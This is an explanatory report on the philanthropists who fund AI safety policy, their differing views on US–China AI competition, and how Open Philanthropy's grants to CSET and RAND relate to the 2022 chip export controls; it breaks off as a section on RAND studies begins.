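# National security, US–China competition and the funders of AI safety policy

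## The funders, their money and the disagreement over China

AI safety policy is the effort to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence through law, regulation, government practice and international agreement. Think tanks, university centers and campaign groups do much of the research and advocacy, and a few wealthy donors pay for a large part of it. Most of these donors believe AI could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about China. Some have paid to build AI expertise within the American defense and foreign-policy world, and some want the United States to win a technological competition. Others think a contest to build superintelligence (AI that would greatly outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) endangers the winner as much as the loser, and they fund dialogue with Beijing or campaigns for a treaty.

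### The main funders

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, a San Francisco grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former journalist. Coefficient Giving investigates and recommends grants, and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, pays most of them. Observer put the foundation's assets at about $10 billion. Commitments to AI work rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and were on course to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Those totals count money promised, some of it over several years, for technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding" (roughly, recruiting and training people). That description doesn't mention policy, so the figures are a poor guide to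 the grantmaker's spending in Washington. In *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its chief executive, Alexander Berger, put giving across all causes at more than $1 billion for 2025.

Moskovitz also invested in 2021 in Anthropic, an AI company whose chief executive argues publicly for holding China back. Forbes India reported that the couple moved the stake, worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, into a nonprofit vehicle to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", in Tuna's words.

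Eric Schmidt, who ran Google for a decade, gives money through several organizations, including the Schmidt Family Foundation, Schmidt Futures and Schmidt Sciences. The clearest figures cover single programs. Schmidt Sciences (2025) announced more than $18 million in AI2050 fellowships for 28 researchers, who work on subjects such as safer models and AI for biology. That figure covers scientific research and excludes his work on China and defense policy, which runs through a separate organization, the Special Competitive Studies Project.

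The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, makes grants and campaigns in its own name. It spent $46.2 million across all its activities in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities, according to its *Finances* page. Its grants came to $7.3 million in 2024, according to its *2024 FLI Audited Financials*. A single donor provided 99% of FLI's 2025 revenue, according to its *Financial Statements* for that year, which also list $45.2 million from a related body, the Lightcone Foundation. FLI's own net assets were $4.3 million at the end of 2025, so the related foundation probably holds the endowment that grew out of a large gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. FLI takes no money from governments or from companies trying to build human-level AI.

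Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is one of FLI's five directors and also a large donor himself. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports $51 million in grants, across all causes, that reached their final recipients in 2024. Much of his giving passes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, mostly related to AI, but also $1.5 million for SecureDNA, a biosecurity project. For 2026 the fund estimated $20–40 million, this time with separate rounds for climate change and animal welfare.

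The fund's procedure makes it hard to infer opinions from its grants. Outside evaluators (twelve in 2025) each estimate how much good an additional dollar would do at each applicant. Tallinn specifies how much to defer to each evaluator, software combines the two sets of judgments, and he can then adjust the amounts. A grant may therefore show only that one or two evaluators liked an organization very much. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which calls for a halt to the race to superintelligence, received a recommendation of $1.6 million, all but $46,000 of it from the evaluators of a single track.

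Longview Philanthropy mostly advises donors, chiefly those who give more than $1 million a year. In *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF*, Longview Philanthropy (2025) reported directing over $50 million in 2025, including money for nuclear weapons policy and research on whether AI systems might be sentient. Its private Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organizations in its first nine months. A much smaller public fund, which had $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, paid for discussions between the United States and China on AI and arms control, among other things.

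Adding these sums together could count some money twice, because Open Philanthropy gave Longview about $16 million in general support in October 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* also lists Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn as contributors to one pooled fund for safety research, alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The disagreement over China is real, but people on different sides of it share boards, advisers and grantees.

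### How China entered the argument

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a New Generation AI Development Plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. American defense and technology circles took notice at once. The following year Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise on what AI meant for American security, and Schmidt became its chair. In its 2021 final report, the commission concluded that the country was unprepared. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the commission asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter export controls on the machines that make semiconductors.

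Export controls limit the sale of technology abroad by requiring sellers to get a license, which the government can refuse. They matter for AI because training the most capable models takes very large numbers of advanced chips, and a few companies in the United States and allied countries dominate the design of those chips and the equipment for making them. The Biden administration imposed broad controls on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Afterwards, according to Transformer, more dramatic ideas spread among officials: that human-level AI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. Transformer is a critic of the race framing, the claim that the two countries are in a contest for AI that one of them will win. It lists its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, among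 the groups that appear to have shaped the administration's thinking.

People who worried about AI safety had a separate reason to think about rivalry. Testing a system takes time, so a developer who fears that a rival will finish first has a reason to test less, and the rival, knowing this, has the same reason. Tuna described the problem to Forbes India as "immense competitive pressure to push the technology forward as quickly as possible" and said that managing the risks takes coordination across companies and countries. Technology executives drew a different lesson from the same rivalry. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

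### Four positions

Some funders and their grantees want to work inside security institutions to make them more careful. They argue that defense and intelligence agencies will buy AI, use it and react to its use by others whatever safety advocates prefer, so these agencies should have staff who know how AI systems fail and can tell a real Chinese advance from a rumor. The usual example is Open Philanthropy's $55 million grant in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University. The argument assumes that such experts will make the institutions more careful, but an institution whose mission is to compete with rivals may use them to compete harder.

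A second group wants to keep the United States ahead, though its members differ more than their opponents suggest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in a 2024 essay that a coalition of democracies should scale up quickly, restrict rivals' access to chips, and then offer authoritarian states a share of the benefits in return for political reform. People who think this way see a lead as partly a safety measure, because a country far ahead can slow down and check its work. The investor Marc Andreessen also argues for winning, but in an essay against AI safety regulation. People who hold the competition-first view in the strict sense think that the lead is the main goal and that safety measures should serve it, or at least not endanger it.

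Those who reject the race altogether want talks between experts and officials, shared safety standards and international institutions. They say that believing in a race helps to bring it about, and some also doubt that China's government is running the race Americans describe. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America expressed the suspicion behind this position to Transformer as a question about "who and what agendas does rivalry serve?" FLI also opposes the race, but it has called for development to stop, which brings it close to the last group.

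Advocates of a halt think that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent system, so it makes no difference who builds one. They want governments to stop the most advanced AI development by law and through a treaty that includes China. Because their proposal depends on Chinese compliance more than any other does, they have to think hardest about how to check it.

### A race and an agreement in numbers

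A small example shows why people with the same fear of losing can end up on opposite sides. Suppose the United States and China each choose between restraint and racing. The numbers below are illustrative; higher is better, and the American result comes first.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **United States races** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

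If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by racing and 8 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 8 each by holding back. A government in this position that cannot see what the other is doing has good reason to want a lead.

Under an agreement with inspections, inspectors have a probability *p* of catching a secret violation early enough for the other side to start racing too. If they do, both sides end with 2. A side that cheats an honest partner can therefore expect 2*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 − 8*p*, compared with 8 for honesty. Cheating is the better choice only when *p* is below one quarter. At a 10% chance of detection, cheating is worth 9.2 and the agreement collapses; at 60%, it is worth 5.2 and both sides do better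 to comply.

Even with inspection at 60%, two governments that each expect betrayal will go on racing, because a country that complies while the other cheats can expect 1.2, less than the 2 it gets by racing from the start. On these numbers, compliance is the better choice if a country thinks the chance that the other will comply is above about 22%. The most modest case for dialogue is that talks only have to raise expectations of compliance past some threshold.

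Much of the disagreement among the funders is about which numbers belong in the table. Someone who expects the first country with human-level AI to dominate permanently might replace the 10 with 100, and inspectors would then have to catch about 94% of violations to remove the incentive to cheat. Someone who supports a halt would put 0 in every cell except mutual restraint, because they believe a race kills the winner too. There would then be no incentive to cheat at any value of *p*, and the task would be to persuade governments that the zeros are right.

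Several funders have also put money into raising *p*. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund ran a round for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", devices built into AI chips that could prove how people use the chips or enforce rules on that use. The fund expected to pay out $4.1 million, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Longview Philanthropy also lists hardware-enabled mechanisms among the fields it helped to start.

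### Kinds of money

A funder's view of China can influence an organization only through the money and the people who come with it, and some kinds of funding give the funder more control than others. A project grant pays for defined work. In its 2026 call for research on trustworthy AI, Schmidt Sciences offered up to $5 million over one to three years for proposals that fit its own research agenda. General support lets the recipient spend the money on anything within its mission. A discretionary gift lets the head of an institution decide how to spend it within a broad purpose, so the donor relies on that person's judgment. An endowment frees the recipient from having to raise money or satisfy future donors.

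About $9.7 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations were matching pledges, payable only if the recipient raised money elsewhere. The fund also cannot recommend grants to charities in "nations considered adversarial to the US". That presumably excludes Chinese organizations, so any money it recommends for cooperation with China would have to go to groups outside the country.

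Under American tax law, a 501(c)(3) charity such as FLI can offer donors a tax deduction, but it may do only limited lobbying and may not take part in election campaigns. A 501(c)(4) social welfare organization can lobby for its cause without that limit, but its donors generally get no deduction. Many groups therefore have both kinds of organization. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round recommended $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety, a charity, and $772,000 for its lobbying counterpart, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. A private foundation like Good Ventures faces stricter rules than other charities and cannot earmark grants for lobbying, so its published grants may understate what its founders personally spend on politics.

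Four kinds of evidence help to establish whether a funder's view of China shaped an organization: what the funder said it wanted at the time, the terms on which it gave, whom the organization hired and where they had worked before, and what the organization then published or proposed on China. The evidence can conflict, as when a donor worried about accidents pays for a center whose staff come from the intelligence agencies and write mostly about chips. Consistent evidence can also mislead, because a funder that picks organizations that already share its opinion will seem to have influenced them even if its money only made them larger.

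## Open Philanthropy and the founding of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that advises the American government on how new technologies affect security. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, and he sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Earlier, he had worked in global health, helped to found New Harvest, a research institute for growing animal products from cells, and spent time at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, also recommended CSET to donors.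 Its *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives Matheny's abilities as the main reason for the recommendation.

Two more grants in 2021, both for general support, brought Open Philanthropy's total to $101.92 million. CSET announced the larger grant as a $42 million increase, but Open Philanthropy's page lists it as $38.92 million, as does Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. The total exceeds $100 million with either figure. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large California funder, gave about $5.3 million in three grants that it lists under *Georgetown University*. Most of that money went to CyberAI, a CSET program on AI and cybersecurity.

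| Date | Funder | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $55,000,000 | 5 years | Launch of CSET |
| November 2019 | Hewlett Foundation | $2,000,000 | 2 years | CyberAI |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $8,000,000 | – | General support |
| August 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $38,920,000 | 3 years | General support |
| March 2022 | Hewlett Foundation | $3,000,000 | 3 years | CyberAI |
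| October 2024 | Hewlett Foundation | $275,000 | 1 year | Support for CSET |

### Danzig's argument and the case for the grant

Open Philanthropy explained the first grant in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It agreed with Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, that officials in national security and foreign policy often care too much about technological superiority. Danzig had made that case in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

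Danzig accepted the armed forces' reasons for wanting a lead and didn't ask them to give it up. The strongest reason is deterrence, since an enemy who expects to lose is less likely to attack. But deterrence works only on people deciding whether to attack, so it can't prevent a software fault or the escape of a pathogen from a laboratory. Danzig concluded from the history of nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks that new, complex and opaque technologies that interact with one another will produce accidents, sabotage and what he called emergent effects, which are properties of a whole system that nobody could find in any single part. He gave the First World War as an example, because he saw it as a consequence of how countries had adapted to new technology.

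He then argued that other countries nearly always acquire a new technology soon after it appears, and that some of them will spend less on safety than the United States does. Each American advance therefore eventually increases the number of powerful systems in the world and the ways they can interact, and some of those systems will be run by less careful operators. So the pursuit of superiority may lower the risk of attack while raising the risk that someone, possibly the United States itself, loses control of a weapon or a machine.

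Danzig thought the Pentagon's usual reassurance, that a human would always make the final decision to use lethal force, offered little protection and would offer less over time. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018) paraphrases his warning that by the time a decision reaches the human operator, it is probably too late. Danzig added in the interview that error matters as much as malevolence, and that the people who make these mistakes are often quite smart.

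He therefore recommended that the military shift some of its effort from preparing for attacks to preparing for accidents. He also wanted it to design systems that recover well from failure, because adding safety after everyone depends on a technology is very expensive and perhaps impossible. The hardest recommendation, by his own account, was that the United States should help its opponents control their own systems, through agreed reporting, shared controls, joint contingency plans, norms and treaties. He argued that this was in the country's own interest, because an accident with a virus or an AI system abroad could become an American problem too.

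An official can't use the argument to decide how much of a lead is worth giving up for safety, because that requires an estimate of the risks, and Danzig said that nobody can reliably make one. A general could accept the whole argument and keep buying the same weapons while budgeting somewhat more for accidents.

Open Philanthropy applied the argument to advanced AI. It thought some of the most important risks were accidents or emergent effects such as arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a country attacks early because it fears losing its weapons. It wrote that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make such risks much worse, and that policymakers who took them seriously could reduce them. The grant was therefore meant, at least in part, to temper the contest for technological advantage. More broadly, Open Philanthropy expected demands for government action on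 AI to become more frequent and wanted good advice to be available by then, whatever the action turned out to be.

Open Philanthropy says it had itself paid for the Danzig report it found persuasive, through a grant in August 2017, and that it then gave CNAS another $400,352 so that Danzig could take his ideas to American officials and to security leaders abroad. A footnote to the CSET grant discloses only the outreach money. Open Philanthropy had been spending money on this view of superiority for more than a year before CSET existed, so it probably didn't invent the view to justify a large grant to people from the intelligence world.

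### The funder's reservations

Open Philanthropy also published its doubts, writing that nobody understood the risks of advanced AI well and that useful advice might not be possible yet as a result. It worried that heavy government involvement in AI, especially regulation, might be premature and harmful, and that CSET could bring it about simply by drawing officials' attention to the subject. It trusted CSET to be careful about this. It described the grant as a bet within its "hits-based" approach, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes, and it expected CSET to face the usual difficulties of a new organization.

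Open Philanthropy's last doubt was about Matheny, and it wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. He left for the White House in 2021. Dewey Murdick, who had been CSET's director of data science, took over, at first as interim director. In August of that year, Open Philanthropy made its second-largest grant to the center, $38.92 million in general support. In *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, an article in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, Murdick said the first grant had been "basically a risk" and the new one was a validation of the center's work and of its effects on policy. Murdick was speaking as the recipient, but a funder with serious doubts about the new leadership seems unlikely to have given that much in general support.

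The list omits the danger that a center which recruited from the security world, briefed it and trained people to work in it might pick up the same attachment to superiority.

### The staff and their research

Open Philanthropy described seven members of the founding team besides Matheny, four of whom had held posts in the security agencies or the White House. Murdick had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security. William Hannas had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's office for open sources. Jamie Baker had served on the White House National Security Council and later as chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces. Michael Sulmeyer had planned cyber policy at the Pentagon.

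The others were Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown scholar of cybersecurity and statecraft; Tessa Baker, who ran operations and had been a consultant to several government agencies; and Helen Toner. Toner had been an analyst at Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing for an Oxford research center. Judging by these biographies, she was the only one of the seven who came from the circle of people already worried about advanced AI.

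Friedman reported in *Georgetown Announces AI-Focused Center* that CSET planned at its launch to work on scientific and industrial competitiveness, the movement of talent and knowledge, and AI's interaction with other technologies. The list did not include accidents. Matheny said CSET chose AI because demand for policy analysis had "grown much faster than the supply."

By the time of the August 2021 grant, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports, on subjects including military AI and robotics patents. Much of the work used data and translated documents to describe what China was doing. One CSET report found that the Chinese military relied on American technology and on factories in Taiwan and South Korea for its AI chips. Officials who believe that China has already caught up can take reassurance from such a finding, or use it to decide where to apply pressure.

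The semiconductor research had this double use too. A study of which chipmaking machines come from Applied Materials in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands or Tokyo Electron in Japan, and how long a buyer would need to replace them, also shows where export controls would hurt. Saif Khan wrote repeatedly on this for CSET, sometimes with Carrick Flynn, who had come from the same Oxford research center as Toner. Other CSET staff wrote about making more chips in the United States, as in the primer *Sustaining and Growing the U.S. Semiconductor Advantage* by Owen Daniels and Will Hunt.

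CSET also worked on accidents and cooperation. In 2019 Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania examined how the United States might engage rival powers on AI safety, and in 2021 Toner and Zachary Arnold published *AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat*. One of the four subjects of Hewlett's first grant for CyberAI was the risk of accidents in cyber operations. Toner also ran a program that gave several million dollars to technical researchers, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). When Khan urged the Senate in March 2021 to control chip exports, he also asked it to look for ways to work with competitors, including China, to avoid a race to the bottom on safety.

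CSET's *Funding Policy* says that the center does not advocate policies or lobby for particular actions, though its researchers may assess what would serve security. In practice, several of them took clear positions on export controls. In September 2020 Matheny, then CSET's director, asked the House Budget Committee for multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment. In 2022 Emily Weinstein told a congressional commission that the United States should lead the creation of a new export-control regime. CSET (2022) noted that Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official with a CSET fellowship, also thought the existing system needed an overhaul.

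### From chip research to the October 2022 controls

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department introduced a license requirement for sales of high-performance AI chips to China, with licenses to be refused by default. It set similar limits on advanced chipmaking equipment. To keep foreign suppliers from taking over the trade, it also used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods that companies abroad make with American technology. The department's stated concerns were weapons design, military use and surveillance. *A Seismic Shift*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, described the new controls as the most expansive export-control action in decades.

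The fullest account of its origins is The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. Before 2021, Buchanan, Khan and Tarun Chhabra co-wrote CSET reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten control over chips and chipmaking equipment. By 2021, all three and Matheny had joined the Biden administration, working in the National Security Council or the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They and other colleagues turned the ideas into a plan to restrict chipmaking equipment, and it later grew to cover AI chips. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect who united the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments behind the plan.

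Alan Estevez, the head of export controls at Commerce, took office in spring 2022 and soon began hearing from White House officials. In *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, he recalled a breakfast with Chhabra and Matheny. Matheny left that summer to run the RAND Corporation, a few months before the rule appeared.

Gregory Allen, an adviser at CSIS, told The Wire China that CSET and the National Security Commission on AI were the two most influential institutions outside government on this question. Matheny led CSET and was a member of the commission, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Still, the link between CSET and the rule is well documented by the standards of think tanks, because the same people wrote the recommendations, took the relevant jobs and drafted the policy.

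There are good reasons to doubt that the controls depended on CSET, though this can only be inferred. The first Trump administration had built most of the tools. In 2019 it put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but many suppliers got around the ban by shipping from outside the United States. In 2020 it used the foreign direct product rule to stop them. It also blacklisted China's leading chipmaker and pressed the Netherlands to block sales of ASML's best machines. Chris McGuire, who led research at the National Security Commission on AI and then joined the Biden White House, said the Trump administration had "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools".

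The demand also came from the top of the administration. Incoming officials were told to work on equipment controls as early as the presidential transition. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed the plan, and Ambrose (2022) named him as an architect of it in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*. President Biden told his staff to keep the chip controls narrow, but to "go for the jugular" in technological competition with China generally. The government wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H100 chip, which was about to enter full production. Chinese military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 added to the urgency.

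The administration may well have already decided to compete harder with China and hired CSET researchers because they had a plan ready. If so, their research did more to shape the controls, and perhaps speed them up, than to cause the decision to restrict China. The argument for a larger effect is that the controls were extended to AI chips, which surprised industry analysts and which less specialized officials might not have attempted.

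Open Philanthropy's own role is harder to establish. None of its three grant pages mentions export controls or suggests that it asked for them. But it paid for most of CSET's work, and the recommendations evidently didn't deter it, since it made the August 2021 grant after Matheny and Khan had publicly called for controls and joined the government.

The result partly conflicts with the reasons for the first grant. In September 2022, three weeks before the rule, Sullivan said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough: "We must maintain as large of a lead as possible." Danzig had warned against a similar outlook. But his argument doesn't rule out the controls, because if powerful technology becomes more dangerous as it spreads to less careful owners, slowing the spread of AI chips could reduce the danger. Danzig also wanted the United States to help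 its opponents avoid accidents, which the controls did not do.

Chhabra later became head of national security policy at Anthropic. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he explained why he thinks the United States needs to keep its advantage over China.

### Money, leadership and direction to 2026

Murdick led CSET for almost five years. Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, succeeded him as interim executive director on September 2, 2025.

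The 2021 grants were supposed to last through 2025. A September 2026 copy of CSET's donor list gives donation ranges without dates, so it doesn't show who has funded the work since then. Open Philanthropy, listed under its old name, is the only donor above $10 million. Hewlett, Google.org and the Musk Foundation are among the donors of $1 million to $10 million. Schmidt Sciences gave less than $200,000. Danzig and Nvidia, whose best chips the 2022 controls kept out of China, each gave less than $15,000.

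CSET's staff now appear to spend more of their time raising money. In 2021 Murdick praised a model that left researchers free of short-term project deliverables. In September 2026 CSET advertised for a *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead* who would contribute to funding proposals, report to funders and meet prospective ones.

The same advertisement, a rough guide to the center's direction, says the research team studies how the United States, its allies and its competitors can make effective use of AI. Past work has covered military planning and how far humans keep judgment and control, the second of which is close to Danzig's concerns. The advertisement lists ten research areas: Applications, Assessment, Biotech, Compete, CyberAI, Data, Peer Watch, Regions, Supply Chains and Workforce. None has accidents or cooperation in its name, though Assessment is probably the closest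 to accidents.

CSET's recent publications have the same emphasis. *Outpaced*, an August 2026 report, recommends changing how the government approves software so that secure American technology reaches soldiers faster. That month, CSET's Sam Bresnick wrote in Barron's about how the Trump administration's AI strategy could affect American competitiveness with China. Security is part of the argument in *Outpaced*, and faster approval of secure systems may prevent some failures, but neither piece is mainly about the dangers of pursuing superiority.

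These examples are a small sample, and a fair count of CSET's reports by theme might show more on accidents than they suggest. CSET's archive of items on China runs to at least 23 pages, but it mixes reports with press appearances, so its length shows only that the subject is central.

CSET did very well on its formal goals from 2019, which were to assess technology in countries of interest to American policymakers, write reports and briefings with practical options, and prepare people for government jobs. Accidents and restraint appear only in the funder's explanation of why it wanted the center. There is much less evidence that CSET made officials less attached to superiority, and its best-documented effect on policy was to help them pursue it.

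CSET's way of choosing subjects may explain some of this. The center bases its research agenda partly on questions that policymakers and other leaders send in, and partly on its staff's own ideas. If Danzig and Open Philanthropy were right about what preoccupied the security world, many of those questions would have been about how to stay ahead of China, and answering them well would have made CSET's researchers more useful to the government.

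## Open Philanthropy's gifts to the RAND Corporation

Matheny, CSET's founding director, became president of the RAND Corporation in July 2022, according to the OECD's profile page *Jason Matheny*. Nine months later, Open Philanthropy began funding RAND too.

RAND, founded in 1948, is a far bigger institution than CSET and studies health care and education as well as war. Most of its work is for governments. According to RAND's *How We're Funded*, it has more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors, and its clients include the Army, the Navy, the National Security Agency and the Indo-Pacific Command. RAND also runs four federally funded research and development centers, which do research for the American government and advise its leaders.

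### The gifts and RAND's budget

Between April 2023 and May 2025, Open Philanthropy made six gifts to RAND, totaling $32 million, from its program on the risks of advanced AI. A seventh gift in September 2025 brought the total to $42 million.

| Date | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5,500,000 | Technology policy training program; research fund |
| October 2023 | $10,500,000 | Training program; graduate school; China studies center; research fund |
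| April 2024 | $2,500,000 | Training program; research fund |
| July 2024 | $5,000,000 | – |
| August 2024 | $6,000,000 | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2,500,000 | Training program; graduate school; China studies center; research fund |
| September 2025 | $10,000,000 | Canary, a project to test AI systems (three years) |

The date of the $6 million gift comes from Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation*. The record of the seventh gift comes from Longterm Wiki's *RAND*, part of a database that copies grant listings.

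The table probably leaves some money out. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a summary of American tax filings, lists nine grants from Good Ventures worth $39.3 million in 2023 and 2024, while the table has five gifts worth $29.5 million for those years. The other $10 million or so may have come from a different Open Philanthropy program, such as biosecurity, but that is a guess. Other donors who worry about AI gave much less. Founders Pledge gave RAND $1 million in 2024, and Jaan Tallinn gave about the same in 2025 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*.

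These gifts are small next to RAND's income. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* report revenue of $510.7 million in the year to September 2024 and $555.7 million in the following year. Open Philanthropy's four gifts in the first year came to $24 million, just under 5% of revenue, and its two in the second came to about 2%. Federal agencies supplied 92% of RAND's revenue from American contracts and grants in the second year. Open Philanthropy paid for most of CSET, but its share of RAND's revenue was too small for it to set the direction of RAND as a whole.

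Open Philanthropy was more important among RAND's donors. RAND recorded $32.7 million in contributions in the year to September 2024, and Open Philanthropy's $24 million would be nearly three quarters of that if RAND classed the gifts as contributions. RAND says it relies on such money for questions that are "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients. Catastrophic risk from AI was probably one of those questions in early 2023, and when few agencies have ordered work on a subject, a donor can pay for much of what an institution does on it. Contributions then nearly tripled from $32.7 million to $96.7 million, and Open Philanthropy's known gifts were only about 13% of the new total.

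### Money at the president's discretion

Open Philanthropy had funded RAND before, giving it $103,000 in 2014 for a study of marijuana legalization in Vermont, a grant described in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation*. RAND researcher Beau Kilmer thought the proposed report would cost at least $123,000, and the state had found $20,000. A Vermont law set some of the topics and a deadline of January 15, 2015. Open Philanthropy listed its reservations: Vermont might not legalize marijuana at all, a cheaper researcher might do nearly as well, and RAND's rates seemed fairly high. After the report came out, Open Philanthropy spoke to Kilmer and looked at the press coverage.

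Other foundations still fund RAND through project grants. The Gates Foundation's *RAND Corporation* (2025) records $2.3 million over 59 months for a study of how automatic enrollment policies affect students' achievement. A foundation that gives a project grant knows what question it is paying RAND to answer and can later check whether RAND answered it.

The April 2023 gift was more than 50 times the size of the Vermont grant, and Matheny could spend it at his discretion. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, recommended it. In a short paragraph explaining the gift, Open Philanthropy said that it was impressed by Matheny's work at IARPA, CSET and the White House and that RAND was well placed to use the money. The paragraph does not include a deadline, a list of studies or any discussion of risks.

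A donor who gives on these terms can choose who spends the money and can decline to give again, but it can't commission a particular finding or stop a study it dislikes. Open Philanthropy had committed five years of money to CSET at the outset, but it gave to RAND in six installments over 25 months, so it had several chances to stop if it disliked what Matheny was doing. It published his plans for the money along with most of the gifts, so he had made at least some of his spending decisions by then, and he may have discussed them with Open Philanthropy first.

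RAND's accounts are another reason to think his discretion had limits. RAND classes money as restricted if the donor has tied it to a purpose or a period. Money that RAND's managers set aside for a purpose stays unrestricted, because they can change their minds. In the year to September 2024, RAND recorded only $3.8 million in contributions without donor restrictions. If Open Philanthropy's $24 million was among the contributions, most of it must have come with a restriction, though perhaps only that RAND would receive it over several years. If RAND booked the gifts as grants instead, we can't tell from this figure whether they were restricted.

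The later gifts were more like project funding. All of the $6 million given in August 2024 went to one center, and the $10 million given in September 2025 was for Canary, which develops ways to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities and shares the results with policymakers. Trevor Levin recommended both gifts, while Muehlhauser recommended at least four of the others, so the change may partly reflect who handled the grants.

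### What Matheny spent it on

The technology policy training program, which resembles CSET's plan to prepare people for government jobs, appears in the descriptions of four gifts. The graduate school, then called the Pardee RAND Graduate School, is now the RAND School of Public Policy. RAND says the school has the country's oldest and largest doctoral program in public policy. It also offers master's degrees in national security policy and technology policy. Open Philanthropy did not specify which of the school's degrees or students it meant to support.

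The China studies center is the most direct sign of interest in China, because Open Philanthropy paid for it from a budget for AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation*, on the October 2023 gift, calls it "a new research center focused on China studies" and gives no reason for it. Such a center could appeal both to someone who wanted to beat China and to someone who suspected that Americans were exaggerating the Chinese threat. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* describes the May 2025 gift with the same list of four uses, word for word, and still calls the center "new" 19 months later. The wording looks copied, so it is a poor guide to how Matheny divided the later money.

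The Technology and Security Policy Center did much of the AI work. Its founding director, Jeff Alstott, had a career much like Matheny's, with posts at IARPA, on the National Security Council and in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he was Assistant Director for Technology Competition and Risks. SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025), his profile for a Singaporean government conference, also describes the center's subject as "technology competition and risks". In an interview with ChinaTalk, he discussed how spreadsheets and tables on chips and energy change decisions in the White House and the Pentagon.

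The Pentagon pays for a great deal of RAND's research on China, so Matheny didn't need Open Philanthropy's money to interest RAND in the subject. RAND (2025) summarized some of this research in a review of its year. Researchers looked at how the Air Force could protect its Pacific bases, all of which Chinese missiles can reach, and judged the Navy's existing force inadequate as China's fleet expands. David Ochmanek of RAND warned that with business as usual "we run a real risk of losing the next war". A RAND report that treats China as a military rival is therefore weak evidence of a donor's influence.

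### Three studies and their implications for China

Open Philanthropy's descriptions name programs and never individual studies, so it is hard to match the money with particular reports. The best candidates are those the AI centers regard as their main achievements. RAND's job advertisement *Associate Director of Operations, CAST* lists these, starting with *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Alstott and three others published in May 2024.

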